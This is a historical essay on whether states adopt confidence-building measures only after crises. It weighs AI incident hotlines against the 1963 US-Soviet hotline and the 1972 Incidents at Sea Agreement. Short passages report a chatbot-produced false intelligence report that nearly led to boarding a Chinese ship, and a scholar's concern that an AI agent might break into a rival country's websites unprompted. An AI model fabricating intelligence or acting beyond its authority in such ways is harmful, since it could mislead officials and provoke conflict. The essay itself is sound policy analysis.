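# Crises and confidence-building measures: AI compared with the Cuban missile crisis, the incidents at sea and later cases

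## What confidence-building measures are, and the claim that they need a crisis

A confidence-building measure is a step rival states take to lower the risk of war by accident or misunderstanding without limiting their weapons. Examples include a telephone line between two capitals, a warning before a missile test, and a rule for how warships behave when they meet. Governments took such steps for centuries before they had a common name for them. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces the name to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In that agreement, 35 states agreed, on a voluntary basis, to exchange information about their major military activities, announce them and let others observe them.

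The best-known confidence-building measures are older than the term. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, a standing direct communication link between governments for use in an emergency. In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 they promised, among other things, to notify each other of planned missile launches. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 sets rules of conduct for the two sides' warships and military aircraft when they meet on or over the high seas.

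The full range is much wider. *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, follows Marie-France Desjardins in dividing the measures into four types: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting military readiness and operations. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) keeps a catalogue, *Military confidence building measures*, for any group of states looking for ideas. Its entries range from hotlines between heads of state to joint sports events and covers for the barrels of ships' guns.

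CNAS defines arms control as an agreement to forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or employing certain weapons. A confidence-building measure, by contrast, leaves arsenals as they are. According to CNAS, Washington and Moscow both accepted after the Cuban missile crisis that war was still possible, but they shared an interest in ensuring that any war would be deliberate rather than accidental.

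The border between confidence-building measures and arms control is blurry. The UN catalogue includes limits on the type and number of weapons in use, which CNAS's definition would put under arms control. The narrower definition is more useful for asking whether confidence-building measures need a crisis, because governments give up much more under arms control. A government that installs a telephone line loses very little, so it would presumably need less of a fright than one that scraps a missile it can't quickly replace.

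*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab hosted, makes a similar point about AI. Such measures can need fewer parties than a treaty. Governments often join them voluntarily, without staking their full credibility, and can change or drop them later. The proceedings add that states dislike any arrangement that exposes too much of their capabilities, and a notification always exposes a little. Even so, governments give up little by joining. Slow adoption is therefore puzzling, unless it comes less from government objections than from senior officials having no reason to attend to the measures this year.

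### The crisis claim

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. This is the usual example given for the claim that states adopt confidence-building measures because of a crisis. By the same reasoning, if governments were slow to agree on hotlines and notifications for AI, it would be because AI had not yet frightened them enough.

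The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, sets out this common argument most fully, without endorsing it. On this view, policymakers and the public struggle to take AI risk seriously because it is abstract and can sound like science fiction, so a "clear instance of AI-caused harm could therefore be necessary" to give international action urgency and legitimacy. After reviewing cases including Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, the newsletter finds that a shock tends to produce an international agreement only where other conditions already hold, such as a competent institution and a solution ready for use.

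GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* makes the nuclear version of the claim. It says that after the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, effective treaties came only after "a near-miss during the Cuban Missile Crisis" and some twenty years of arms racing. WWSG's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* gives nearly the same interval and mentions the missile crisis among the events in it. Both passages are about treaties and limits on weapons, so they support the claim about hotlines only loosely. They also give only a sequence of events, which doesn't show which of them brought about an agreement.

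The bluntest version of the claim comes from a reader of Geopolitechs, who commented that the world has yet to see an AI catastrophe "significant enough to alter the collective consciousness of humanity". This is only a reader's comment, but it gives an interesting reason to doubt the Cuban parallel. The commenter argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because people saw what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If that is right, the crisis of 1962 frightened governments because a real catastrophe had come before it, and an AI scare without a comparable precedent might frighten them much less. Specialists also disagree about the whole comparison. According to *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, some commentators find nuclear analogies constructive for AI policy and others think they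 are an irrelevant distraction.

The same history can also be used to argue for moving early. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) wrote, "We can’t afford to wait for the AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis." That advice makes sense only if a crisis is not strictly necessary. But Ruhl does credit the 1962 crisis with giving Washington and Moscow a shared habit of crisis communication, which he finds missing between Washington and Beijing. During the spy balloon episode of February 2023, as Shoker and colleagues recount, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. The claim that these measures need a crisis is about adoption, and two governments might adopt a measure without a crisis and then not use it.

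### A strong form and a weak form

The crisis claim has a strong form, that no measure is adopted without a crisis, and a weak form, that a crisis only speeds the adoption of an idea already at hand. None of the writers above quite asserts the strong form about confidence-building measures for AI; The Option Space comes closest, with the word "could". But people shift between the two forms, and the difference matters for anyone deciding what to do before a crisis. An early signature is worth trying for if only the weak form is true. If the strong form is true, that effort is wasted, and diplomats can do no more than have a draft ready.

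The strong form of the claim would be false if rivals had adopted even one confidence-building measure without a crisis behind it. The Option Space cites the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty as agreements that states negotiated before any major disaster. Both treaties impose real restrictions, which confidence-building measures typically don't, so they are only indirect evidence. Still, if states can agree to restrictions without a disaster, it would be odd if they could never agree to less demanding measures without one.

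A possible example of an AI confidence-building measure that didn't follow an AI crisis dates from November 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi then endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* recalls. Whether their statement counts as a confidence-building measure depends on the definition. CNAS lists mutual statements of principles among the measures that states could adopt for military AI, and if the statement counts, the strong form of the claim was already false for AI in 2024. The standard UN definition, which Puscas quotes, refers to "planned procedures". The presidents' statement had no procedure attached, so under that definition it doesn't disprove the strong form.

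A defender of the strong form of the claim can answer most counterexamples by looking back for an earlier crisis, since the Cold War had many alarms. A fair test has to set in advance how grave the event must be, how long before the agreement it can have happened, and whether it must involve the danger that the measure addresses. A scare over Berlin shouldn't count as the cause of a rule about ships merely because it came earlier.

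Crises that led to no confidence-building measures do not contradict the strong form of the claim, which is only that a crisis is necessary. They do count against the weak form. If a proposal is ready and repeated crises pass without its adoption, then crises do little to speed adoption.

The weak form is otherwise harder to refute, because it compares what happened with what would have happened. Ruhl concedes that it is hard to tell whether hotlines work at all, since nobody can rerun history without them, and the same difficulty applies to how hotlines came about. Documents can help by showing that negotiators were already close to agreement and kept the same pace after the crisis, in which case the crisis sped nothing up. They may instead show that nobody had thought of the measure until the crisis exposed the need for it. That would count against the weak form for the opposite reason,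 because the crisis would have prompted the idea as well as sped up the agreement.

The choice of cases matters as much as the documents. Anyone who starts with successful measures and looks backwards will nearly always find an earlier alarm. This sample leaves out the alarms that produced no agreement, so researchers can't use it to tell whether agreements follow crises more often than they follow quiet years.

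Experts already had ideas for confidence-building measures on AI. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that a Chinese scholar was proposing a military hotline for AI incidents, through a US–China dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Governments as a group were less far along. Puscas found in July 2024 that states had not discussed what such measures might contain at length in multilateral settings. They also disagreed about what the measures were for. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, some insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace a binding treaty, while others treated them as a goal in their own right. This disagreement is a reason for delay unrelated to the lack of a crisis, and anyone who blames the delay on calm alone has to explain why it didn't matter.

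### What counts as a crisis

Both forms of the claim depend on the word "crisis", which people use loosely, so three narrower terms help. A near-miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. For example, The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* relays a CNN story that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 based on a false intelligence report that someone had produced with a chatbot.

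A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. The ship episode was a near-miss that fell far short of this. It caused no reported harm and stayed out of the news for months, and when the story came out, Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that no one seemed to care. But public notice may matter less for a hotline than for a law, because a handful of officials can negotiate a hotline, and they know about near-misses that voters never hear of.

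People debating AI favour the term "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that shows a danger clearly enough to prompt action. The Option Space uses it broadly enough to include the discovery of the ozone hole and, arguably, the release of ChatGPT, so a warning shot need not hurt anybody. If people apply the term only to events that did prompt action, then "warning shots lead to action" is true by definition and explains nothing. To avoid this, analysts have to judge an event by what it revealed at the time, before they look at what governments did next.

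All of these terms suggest a single event with a date. Danger can also build up through a series of collisions, malfunctions or intrusions, none of which would prompt a president to act by itself. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, responded to a series of incidents. Smaller events can also lead to measures that become useful after a larger one. The Option Space describes how the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant produced no treaty but led the American industry to set up its own inspection body, which became the model for a worldwide association of operators after Chernobyl in 1986.

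The strong form of the claim is usually taken to mean that a confidence-building measure requires one major scare. If a run of minor incidents can lead to a measure, that version is false. The claim could then be kept only by counting the whole run as a crisis, but it would mean little more than that governments respond to problems they have.

Kennedy (2026), in *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes Zilan Qian, a scholar at the think tank GovAI, who wants a warning system between Washington and Beijing so that "small incidents" do not escalate. She worries that an AI agent (a system that uses software tools and the internet to carry out tasks over many steps) might break into the other country's websites on its own, and that this might look like a deliberate attack. On this view, small incidents are the reason for the confidence-building measure and a crisis is what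 it should prevent, so waiting for a crisis would defeat its purpose.

In 2026 AI agents caused serious incidents outside the companies that ran them, and in September American officials announced plans for a communication line between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents. The claim that confidence-building measures need a crisis can therefore be tested against an AI case. However, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the two presidents' summit ended without a formal AI agreement, still placed the first AI crisis in the future.

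## The Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 hotline

People had proposed a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders as early as 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, but without success, as Miller notes in *Nuclear Hotlines*. One early advocate was Thomas Schelling, a Harvard professor who had worked on nuclear war policy for the US Defense Department. He argued that heads of government might have no quick way to reach each other unless somebody had thought to provide one beforehand. He wanted such contact to help prevent war, but also because the two sides would have to communicate to limit or end any fighting that did start.

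*High-Stakes Hotline*, a newspaper column (Clavin, 2025), describes how the magazine editor Jess Gorkin repeatedly pressed both 1960 presidential candidates, John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon, to support a hotline. He also approached the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, in person during Khrushchev's visit to the United States. Officials in both countries objected, and his efforts failed.

The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), a secret memorandum on a telephone between the White House and the Kremlin, records some of the American objections. But the agency's analysts saw a clear benefit in one case. If one country lost control of a missile or bomber and it headed for the other country, the first country's leader could call the other leader to explain. The other leader would probably believe him, because an attacker would be unlikely to start a war with a single weapon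 and a warning. The threatened country could then go on alert instead of striking first in panic.

The analysts expected a telephone to help less in most other emergencies. A leader might be away from it, interpreters would slow the conversation, and he often couldn't explain immediately what his own forces had just done. The analysts worried more about bluffing. Governments often keep their intentions ambiguous on purpose in a crisis, so a direct line would let one leader demand answers the other didn't want to give, which might make matters worse.

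The analysts thought Khrushchev would probably like the idea, partly for the prestige, but might call to complain every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near the Soviet Union. They also expected trouble with allies on both sides. Chinese leaders would suspect a Soviet deal with Washington. Konrad Adenauer of West Germany and Charles de Gaulle of France would fear that the superpowers were deciding NATO's business without them.

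Diplomats were meanwhile working on the same problem in disarmament talks. Soviet officials proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A conference of experts on the subject met in Geneva in 1958 without conclusive results. Near the end of the Eisenhower administration, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates sorted possible arms control measures for the secretary of state. In *Letter From Gates to Herter*, he listed ways of making accidental war less likely among the measures Washington could already negotiate.

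Both the American and Soviet governments had formally proposed better communications between heads of government by July 1962, three months before the missile crisis and a year before they signed the hotline agreement. Kennedy's disarmament programme of September 1961 included a commission to study, among other things, "failure of communication". The American draft treaty of 18 April 1962 proposed rapid and reliable communications among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet draft of March 1962 had contained nothing on accidental war, but on 16 July the Soviet delegation added amendments calling for advance notice of large military movements, an exchange of military missions, and better communications between heads of government.

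The United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree on a hotline in 1962 because each had put it inside a draft treaty on general and complete disarmament, a plan to disarm the whole world in stages. Atomic Archive's history describes the Soviet measures as "not separable from the rest of the Soviet program", which in effect made the hotline depend on an agreement to abolish armies. The Soviet amendments also tied advance notice to a ban on joint manoeuvres by two or more states, which would have stopped NATO from training as an alliance.

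Kennedy wasn't pressing for a line either. On 23 July 1962, a week after the Soviet amendments, a reporter asked whether he planned a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. Kennedy said he had not done that. He said the two governments could already communicate and the problem was their differing viewpoints.

### Communication in October 1962

During the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate largely through ordinary diplomatic channels. Staff had to encode, transmit, decode, translate and deliver each message. Clavin says official messages usually took six hours to deliver. His worst case is the 3,000-word letter in which Khrushchev first offered a settlement, which took the Americans nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. By the time they had drafted a reply, a tougher Soviet message had arrived, demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. These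 figures come from a newspaper column and are best taken as approximate, but they fit the delays of "many hours" in a history that Miller quotes.

According to Miller, the contradictory letters left Kennedy and his advisers basing decisions on guesses about Moscow's intentions. Both governments improvised, passing messages through television correspondents, who were quicker than diplomats. Khrushchev sent one message over Radio Moscow because it was faster than his foreign ministry, according to Today in History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers*, which gives no evidence for his motive. But broadcasting an offer makes it public, so the sender will find it harder to retreat from it.

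Slow transmission was only part of the trouble. A faster line would have delivered two contradictory letters sooner without resolving the contradiction. Its main advantage is that the recipient can ask which letter stands and get an answer in time to use it. According to Clavin, some of Kennedy's advisers believed that quicker messages might have prevented the crisis or at least shortened it. Prevention seems unlikely, since Khrushchev had sent the missiles to Cuba in secret and would hardly have disclosed them just because a better line was available. This was the CIA's point about deliberate ambiguity. A quicker settlement is more plausible, because by late October both leaders wanted a way out.

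### From the working paper to the first message

On 12 December 1962 the American delegation submitted a working paper on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. The committee's *Rapport de la Conférence du Comité des dix-huit puissances sur le désarmement* (1963) contains the text. Much of the content had appeared in the earlier drafts, but the terms were much looser. States could adopt the measures together or individually, and could do so before any disarmament programme began. The Americans called most of the measures experimental and warned against expecting too much from the early steps.

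Soviet leaders turned to other matters first. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the period of acute tension in the Caribbean was over and that both sides were free to deal with other urgent business, above all ending nuclear tests. In February 1963 the Soviet delegation proposed a declaration against basing nuclear missiles, bombers and missile submarines on foreign territory. Eight days later it proposed a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The Soviet government did not announce that it accepted the direct link until 5 April, sixteen weeks after the American paper.

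After that the two sides moved fast. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, the American and Soviet representatives in Geneva, were to open talks on 9 April, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. “Hot Line” Interest*. They signed the agreement on 20 June. Miller calls it the first bilateral US-Soviet arms control agreement, using the term more broadly than CNAS does, since the agreement limited no weapons. Technicians exchanged test messages between the capitals, and *Moscow-Washington hot line up and running* reports that officials pronounced the line in working order on 26 August. It went into operation on 30 August, a little under nine months after the working paper.

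The hotline consisted of teletype machines in each capital, which printed typed messages sent over a wire. It was never a red telephone. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The backup proved useful. Clavin reports that a Danish bulldozer operator once cut the cable by accident and that a Finnish farmer later ploughed it up.

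The American terminal was in the Pentagon. Each side wrote in its own language and left translation to the recipient, as the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains, so each country needed the other's machines. According to Clavin, four American teleprinters went to Moscow and four East German ones with Cyrillic letters to Washington.

In the December paper, the Americans had argued for text because poor reception or a bad translation could garble a spoken conversation. Text also gave the reader time to think before answering. This removed one of the CIA's 1961 objections, which had been to a telephone. The Americans also wanted to keep the line for emergencies, such as a sudden military crisis that moved too fast for normal consultation, and feared that other uses would reduce its value.

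By the 1970s, according to a document from the National Security Archive (1977), Pentagon staff had to confirm with the White House that a message was authentic and had the president's approval before sending it to Moscow. This could take as little as five minutes, not counting translation in Moscow, compared with half a day for Khrushchev's letter.

### The 1967 war

The Americans first used the hotline in earnest when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, according to the Arms Control Association. It was first seriously tested during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides and each feared that its allies would drag it into a direct clash. The two governments exchanged about twenty messages over the hotline. President Lyndon Johnson assured the Soviet leaders that he was trying to restrain Israel, and the Americans explained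 their fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, which might have looked like preparations to intervene.

The State Department's history presents this as proof of the hotline's worth. Miller, who draws on the declassified messages, is more reserved. Premier Alexei Kosygin complained repeatedly that Israel's actions didn't match Johnson's assurances. On 10 June he threatened military action if the war didn't stop within hours, and warned of "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson answered by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The danger passed, at least partly because Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that at this one critical moment the hotline intensified the crisis.

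The CIA had foreseen that a Soviet premier might use a direct line to apply pressure, and Kosygin did. It had also feared constant complaints, but both governments used the hotline sparingly. They didn't use it at all in the tense weeks before the war, when clarifying intentions might have been most useful. Still, Kosygin's threat reached Johnson quickly and in Kosygin's own words. The 1967 messages show two governments using the hotline for roughly its intended purpose four years after they installed it, even though neither leader from the missile crisis was still in office, but they don't show that it prevented a war.

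### The rest of the working paper

The hotline was one of six measures the Americans proposed in December 1962. The other five show more clearly what the crisis did and did not change.

| Measure | What the Americans proposed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency communications | A direct link between capitals for military crises | Adopted in 1963 |
| Advance notification | Written notice, about seven days ahead for major activities, of large movements by troops, warships or aircraft, and of unusually numerous long-range missile launches | Not then; adopted in part later, beginning with missile launches in 1971 |
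| Observation posts | Small teams at chosen ports, railway junctions, main road crossings and perhaps airfields | Never adopted as a network of fixed posts |
| Additional observation | Aircraft, mobile ground teams and overlapping radars | Not then; inspections and overflights followed in Europe in the 1980s and 1990s |
| Military missions | Senior officers accredited to the other side's military headquarters | Not adopted by Washington and Moscow during the Cold War |
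| International commission | A small body of technical and military experts to study the risks of war and suggest further measures | Never adopted |

The Americans also suggested a joint central office to receive and pass on advance notifications. The nearest later equivalent is the pair of centres that the two governments agreed in September 1987, nearly 25 years later, to set up. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe these as an always-open channel for messages about arms control treaties and related measures.

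The Americans did try to follow the hotline with other measures on the list. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-Second Meeting* (1963) covers a session on 16 August, two weeks before the line opened. Stelle, the American delegate, said his delegation had concentrated on reducing the risk of unintentional war because it expected early agreement there, and he took the hotline as a sign that this had been right. He then said the United States would accept ground observation posts alone, without the notifications, aircraft and radars that would make them more useful. He also asked whether Moscow still made such posts conditional on troop reductions and a nuclear-free zone.

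In his opening remarks, Tsarapkin asked instead for a non-aggression pact and for frozen or reduced military budgets. On 4 November, more than a year after the crisis, a delegate at the United Nations' *First Committee, 1325th Meeting* (1963) was still urging the Geneva committee to take up measures against war by accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. The two governments had succeeded in agreeing on the hotline, but this didn't lead them to adopt the other measures.

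Fear alone was not enough to secure agreement on most of the proposals. The same delegation had made all six on the same day, in response to the crisis. Three of them (the link, advance notification and military missions) had also appeared in the Soviet amendments of July 1962, so Moscow had no objection to them in principle. Of those three, the two governments agreed only on the link in 1963.

Unlike most of the measures on the list, the hotline was unintrusive. The Americans had specified that each state would run the part of the circuit on its own territory and that no personnel would be exchanged. Each government would also reveal only what it chose to type. Observation posts, mobile teams and military missions would have put foreign officers where they could watch the host's forces. Advance notification needed no foreign officers, but it required a government to reveal its military plans.

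The treaty banning most nuclear tests, which the two governments and Britain also concluded that summer, fits the same pattern. It demanded more than a hotline did because it limited weapons development. In his December letter, Khrushchev had offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil to get a complete ban. The treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He had written that each country could detect these with its own instruments. Underground tests, the subject of the dispute over inspectors, stayed legal.

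The hotline was also the measure that most directly addressed what had gone wrong in October 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev struggled to get letters to each other. It may therefore have succeeded because it was the least intrusive proposal or because it was the closest to the leaders' own experience, and six proposals are too few to separate the two explanations. Advance notification comes nearest to a test. It was also fairly unintrusive, but it had less to do with the leaders' trouble in October, and it was delayed. This suggests that the experience mattered, although the Soviet wish to couple notification with a ban on joint manoeuvres could explain the delay equally well.

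### How much the crisis caused

The idea of a hotline predated the crisis. Schelling and Gorkin had argued for one, the CIA had analysed it and both governments had put better communications into their drafts. The crisis did little to answer the objections to a hotline. Using text avoided the problem of live interpretation, but a leader could still bluff or threaten over a teletype. However, leaders gave these objections less weight after they had tried to manage the crisis without a link.

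Kennedy's case is the clearest. In July 1962 he thought that communications weren't the problem. In December his delegation proposed a link that Moscow could accept without agreeing to anything else. In a speech on 10 June 1963, ten days before the signing, he said that the link could help to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" in a crisis, which closely describes the trouble he faced in October 1962. He might have changed his mind anyway, but nothing else between July and December explains the change nearly as well.

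The link's low cost explains why the two governments chose it over observation posts, but not why they agreed when they did, since it would have been just as cheap in July 1962. The existing drafts do not explain the timing either. Once the leaders were interested, the drafts helped negotiators get from Soviet acceptance to signature in only eleven weeks, but they had been available before the crisis and had not led to an agreement. Low cost and ready drafts made a quick agreement possible, but something else had to persuade the two governments to take the link out of their disarmament plans and treat it separately.

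Moscow's reasons for accepting the link in April are less certain, because this evidence does not include the Soviet records that would show them. In his December letter, Khrushchev wrote that by settling the crisis he and Kennedy had saved humanity from the imminent use of nuclear weapons, and that they could surely manage the simpler matter of ending tests. He thus saw the crisis as a reason to pursue agreements in general, starting with a test ban. If fear alone had moved him, he would probably have accepted the link while the fear was fresh, instead of waiting sixteen weeks and pressing other proposals in the meantime.

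Khrushchev may also have had less to lose by agreeing to a direct line in 1963. The CIA had expected Chinese suspicion to count against one, but Chinese leaders attacked him anyway over his retreat from Cuba. If this made him more willing to deal with Washington, that willingness was partly a result of the crisis, though unrelated to its slow telegrams.

The Arms Control Association holds that "it is no coincidence" that the agreement came within months of the crisis, which seems right. Miller finds that an idea that had failed in 1958 suddenly became appealing and feasible. The 1963 hotline is therefore good evidence for the weak form of the crisis claim, that a crisis speeds the adoption of an existing idea. In July 1962 the two governments had drafted similar wording but had no prospect of signing it, and within a year they had signed. Without the crisis, the link would probably have remained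 a proposal in the disarmament drafts for some years longer.

The hotline case gives much less support to the strong form of the claim, that no measure is adopted without a crisis. One case of a measure following a crisis can't show that the crisis was necessary. By July 1962, before the missile crisis, the Soviet delegation had gone from saying nothing about communications to proposing them. A later compromise might have separated the hotline from the rest of the proposals even without the crisis.

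The next hotlines also took less pressure to establish. France agreed on a direct line with Moscow in 1966 and Britain did so in 1967, neither prompted by a missile crisis of its own. Both were copying an arrangement that already worked, so their decision was easier than Kennedy and Khrushchev's. The CIA had expected de Gaulle to resent a line between Washington and Moscow, but he was president of France when it got its own.

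## Naval incidents, nuclear accidents and the agreements of 1971 and 1972

The rules for warships took far longer to agree than the hotline, and they did not follow a single crisis. In the 1950s most of the dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces were in the air, because American planes flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to find radars. More than a hundred airmen died in that phase, according to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, a history by the American naval historian David Winkler. Satellites then took over much of this work, and in the 1960s the dangerous encounters shifted to the sea.

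At first the Soviet navy sent unarmed spy trawlers, which got in the way of American aircraft carriers but could hardly start a battle. Later in the decade it sent warships. In a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), Winkler describes Soviet crews aiming weapons at American carrier groups, firing flares, dazzling them with searchlights and steering dangerously close while the carriers were launching planes or refueling. A carrier has to hold a steady course to do either, so a ship that crosses ahead of it can force it to stop launching or refueling.

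Soviet officers also complained, mainly about American jets that flew low over their ships and shadowed their merchant vessels. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, had joined in this "running game of chicken" as a captain in the Baltic in 1962, and he admitted that both sides played it.

### The USS Walker collisions

On 9 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer began to shadow the American carrier Hornet in the Sea of Japan. The next morning the destroyer USS Walker took over keeping it away. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016), also by Winkler, cites an observer who counted fourteen approaches to within 100 yards in about two hours, two of them to within 50 feet. Just after eleven o'clock the two ships scraped along each other for about a minute. The Walker tore a radio antenna, and the Soviet ship's whaleboat was left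 dangling in the water. On 11 May a second Soviet destroyer and the Walker collided, leaving each with a small hole above the waterline. Nobody appeared to be hurt on either day.

Historians disagree about which Soviet ship was in the first collision. Winkler and other American writers call it the Besslednyi. Streifer and Sabitov (2020), in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, argue that it was the Veskii, a destroyer of the same class. Their main witness is Anatoly Sobolev, who told a Vladivostok newspaper in 2005 that he had commanded the Veskii during the collision. The Americans seem to have identified the ship by its hull number, 022, which the Besslednyi had carried when it met the Walker the summer before. But the Soviet navy changed its hull numbers, sometimes to confuse foreigners, and the American inquiry report does not include the ship's name. The ship was probably the Veskii,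 since a captain is unlikely to be wrong about which ship he commanded.

The two navies also disagreed about blame. The American inquiry held the Soviet ships responsible and cleared the Walker's captain. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, told the newspaper Izvestia that the Walker had approached with its fenders already lowered, which he took as proof of intent. The Walker's captain was just as sure that the second Soviet destroyer had rammed him on purpose. It had accused him by signal lamp within two minutes of the impact, so he thought the crew must have prepared the message beforehand. In that exchange, each ship accused the other of breaking the international rules for preventing collisions. The navies had no agreed way to settle who had broken those rules, and the rules did little to stop a captain from deliberately harassing another ship.

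The collisions made front pages in the United States, and both governments protested formally. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested letting American captains use their weapons. Gorshkov called this irresponsible and said it was "not hard to imagine" what might happen if warships began shooting whenever they collided. Within the week of the collisions, both sides had said publicly that they understood how a minor collision could lead to a battle.

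### Two and a half years without an answer

President Johnson's administration proposed talks on safety at sea the following spring. The Federation of American Scientists dates the proposal to March 1968, while Winkler gives 16 April. In the meantime there had been another collision, between an American destroyer and a Soviet freighter in the Sea of Japan on 31 January. At least five Soviet ships were watching American task groups at the time, according to the CIA's *The President's Daily Brief* (1968). The collision left a three-foot hole above the waterline of the destroyer, the USS Rowan, according to a separate CIA report. North Korea had seized the American spy ship Pueblo eight days earlier, so tensions in those waters were already high.

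Soviet officials ignored the American proposal, and continued to do so after 25 May 1968, when a Soviet bomber making repeated close passes of the carrier Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, puts the Walker collisions two weeks before this crash, but they happened a year before it. The mistake matters a little here because it makes the events look like a single crisis.

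The Soviet answer came on 10 November 1970, when Georgi Korniyenko of the foreign ministry told Boris Klosson, who was then running the American embassy in Moscow, that his side was ready to talk. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had cut in front of the British carrier Ark Royal in the Mediterranean. The carrier hit the destroyer and knocked seven sailors overboard, two of whom died.

Klosson wondered whether this collision had prompted the Soviet reply. Winkler doubts it, arguing that no government bureaucracy reacts so quickly. He is probably right, especially as Korniyenko already had a place and a rough date to suggest for the meeting.

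Klosson's other guess was that Moscow wanted to make up for the Scherrer case. In October an American general, Edward Scherrer, had landed in Soviet Armenia by mistake after his plane flew into a storm, and the Soviet authorities held him and his companions for nearly three weeks. Korniyenko and Klosson were meeting because of this dispute. Winkler thinks it explains the timing of the acceptance but not the decision itself, for which he suggests several deeper motives:

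- The fleet had grown so fast that men in their early thirties commanded its newest ships, and senior officers worried about their judgement.
- The Soviet merchant fleet had more than tripled its capacity since 1958, to over 13 million tons, and Western navies could threaten it.
- No other Soviet service had a direct relationship with its American counterpart, so talks would raise the navy's standing at home.
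- A bilateral agreement would make the US Navy treat the Soviet navy as an equal, which in conventional fighting power it was not.
- Neither country wanted to lose ships, or start a war, through an officer's mistake.

The evidence for the first motive is thin. During the 1971 talks, a senior Soviet captain told an American delegate, Robert Congdon, that this motive was one of the reasons the Americans had been invited, and Congdon repeated the remark to Winkler two decades later. Much of the other evidence is inference by American officers and diplomats. McKinney complains that Winkler uses almost no Russian sources, which leaves Soviet thinking about the incidents largely unknown.

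The incidents explain why there was an offer to accept, but they can't explain why Moscow accepted in 1970 what it had ignored in 1968, when the incidents were already serious. The growth of the Soviet navy fits the delay better. It put more ships and inexperienced captains at risk each year, and by the spring of 1970 the navy could stage an exercise called Okean with some 200 ships around the world. With a navy that large, Moscow had less reason to fear that rules would simply protect American dominance.

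Détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow, could also explain the acceptance. The two governments had opened talks on limiting strategic arms in November 1969, and a modest naval agreement suited that policy. The fleet's growth and détente overlapped, and without Soviet documents nobody can say which mattered more. The 1972 summit does not explain the acceptance, because the two governments announced it only later, in October 1971, but it did help them conclude the agreement.

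### The negotiations

President Nixon's staff treated the talks as a matter of military advantage as well as safety. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a preparatory study that was to examine "the military and intelligence factors involved" in particular. The first round followed in Moscow in October 1971, and John Warner, the under secretary of the navy, led the American side.

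The main dispute was over the Soviet delegation's proposal for a fixed limit on how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. The Americans refused, partly because a limit would hinder their spying. Soviet intelligence could inspect American ships when they opened to visitors in hundreds of foreign ports, while American intelligence had to get close to Soviet ships at sea. The Americans also feared setting a precedent for the wider law of the sea negotiations then under way. American participants later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal had probably been a sincere attempt to make encounters safer.

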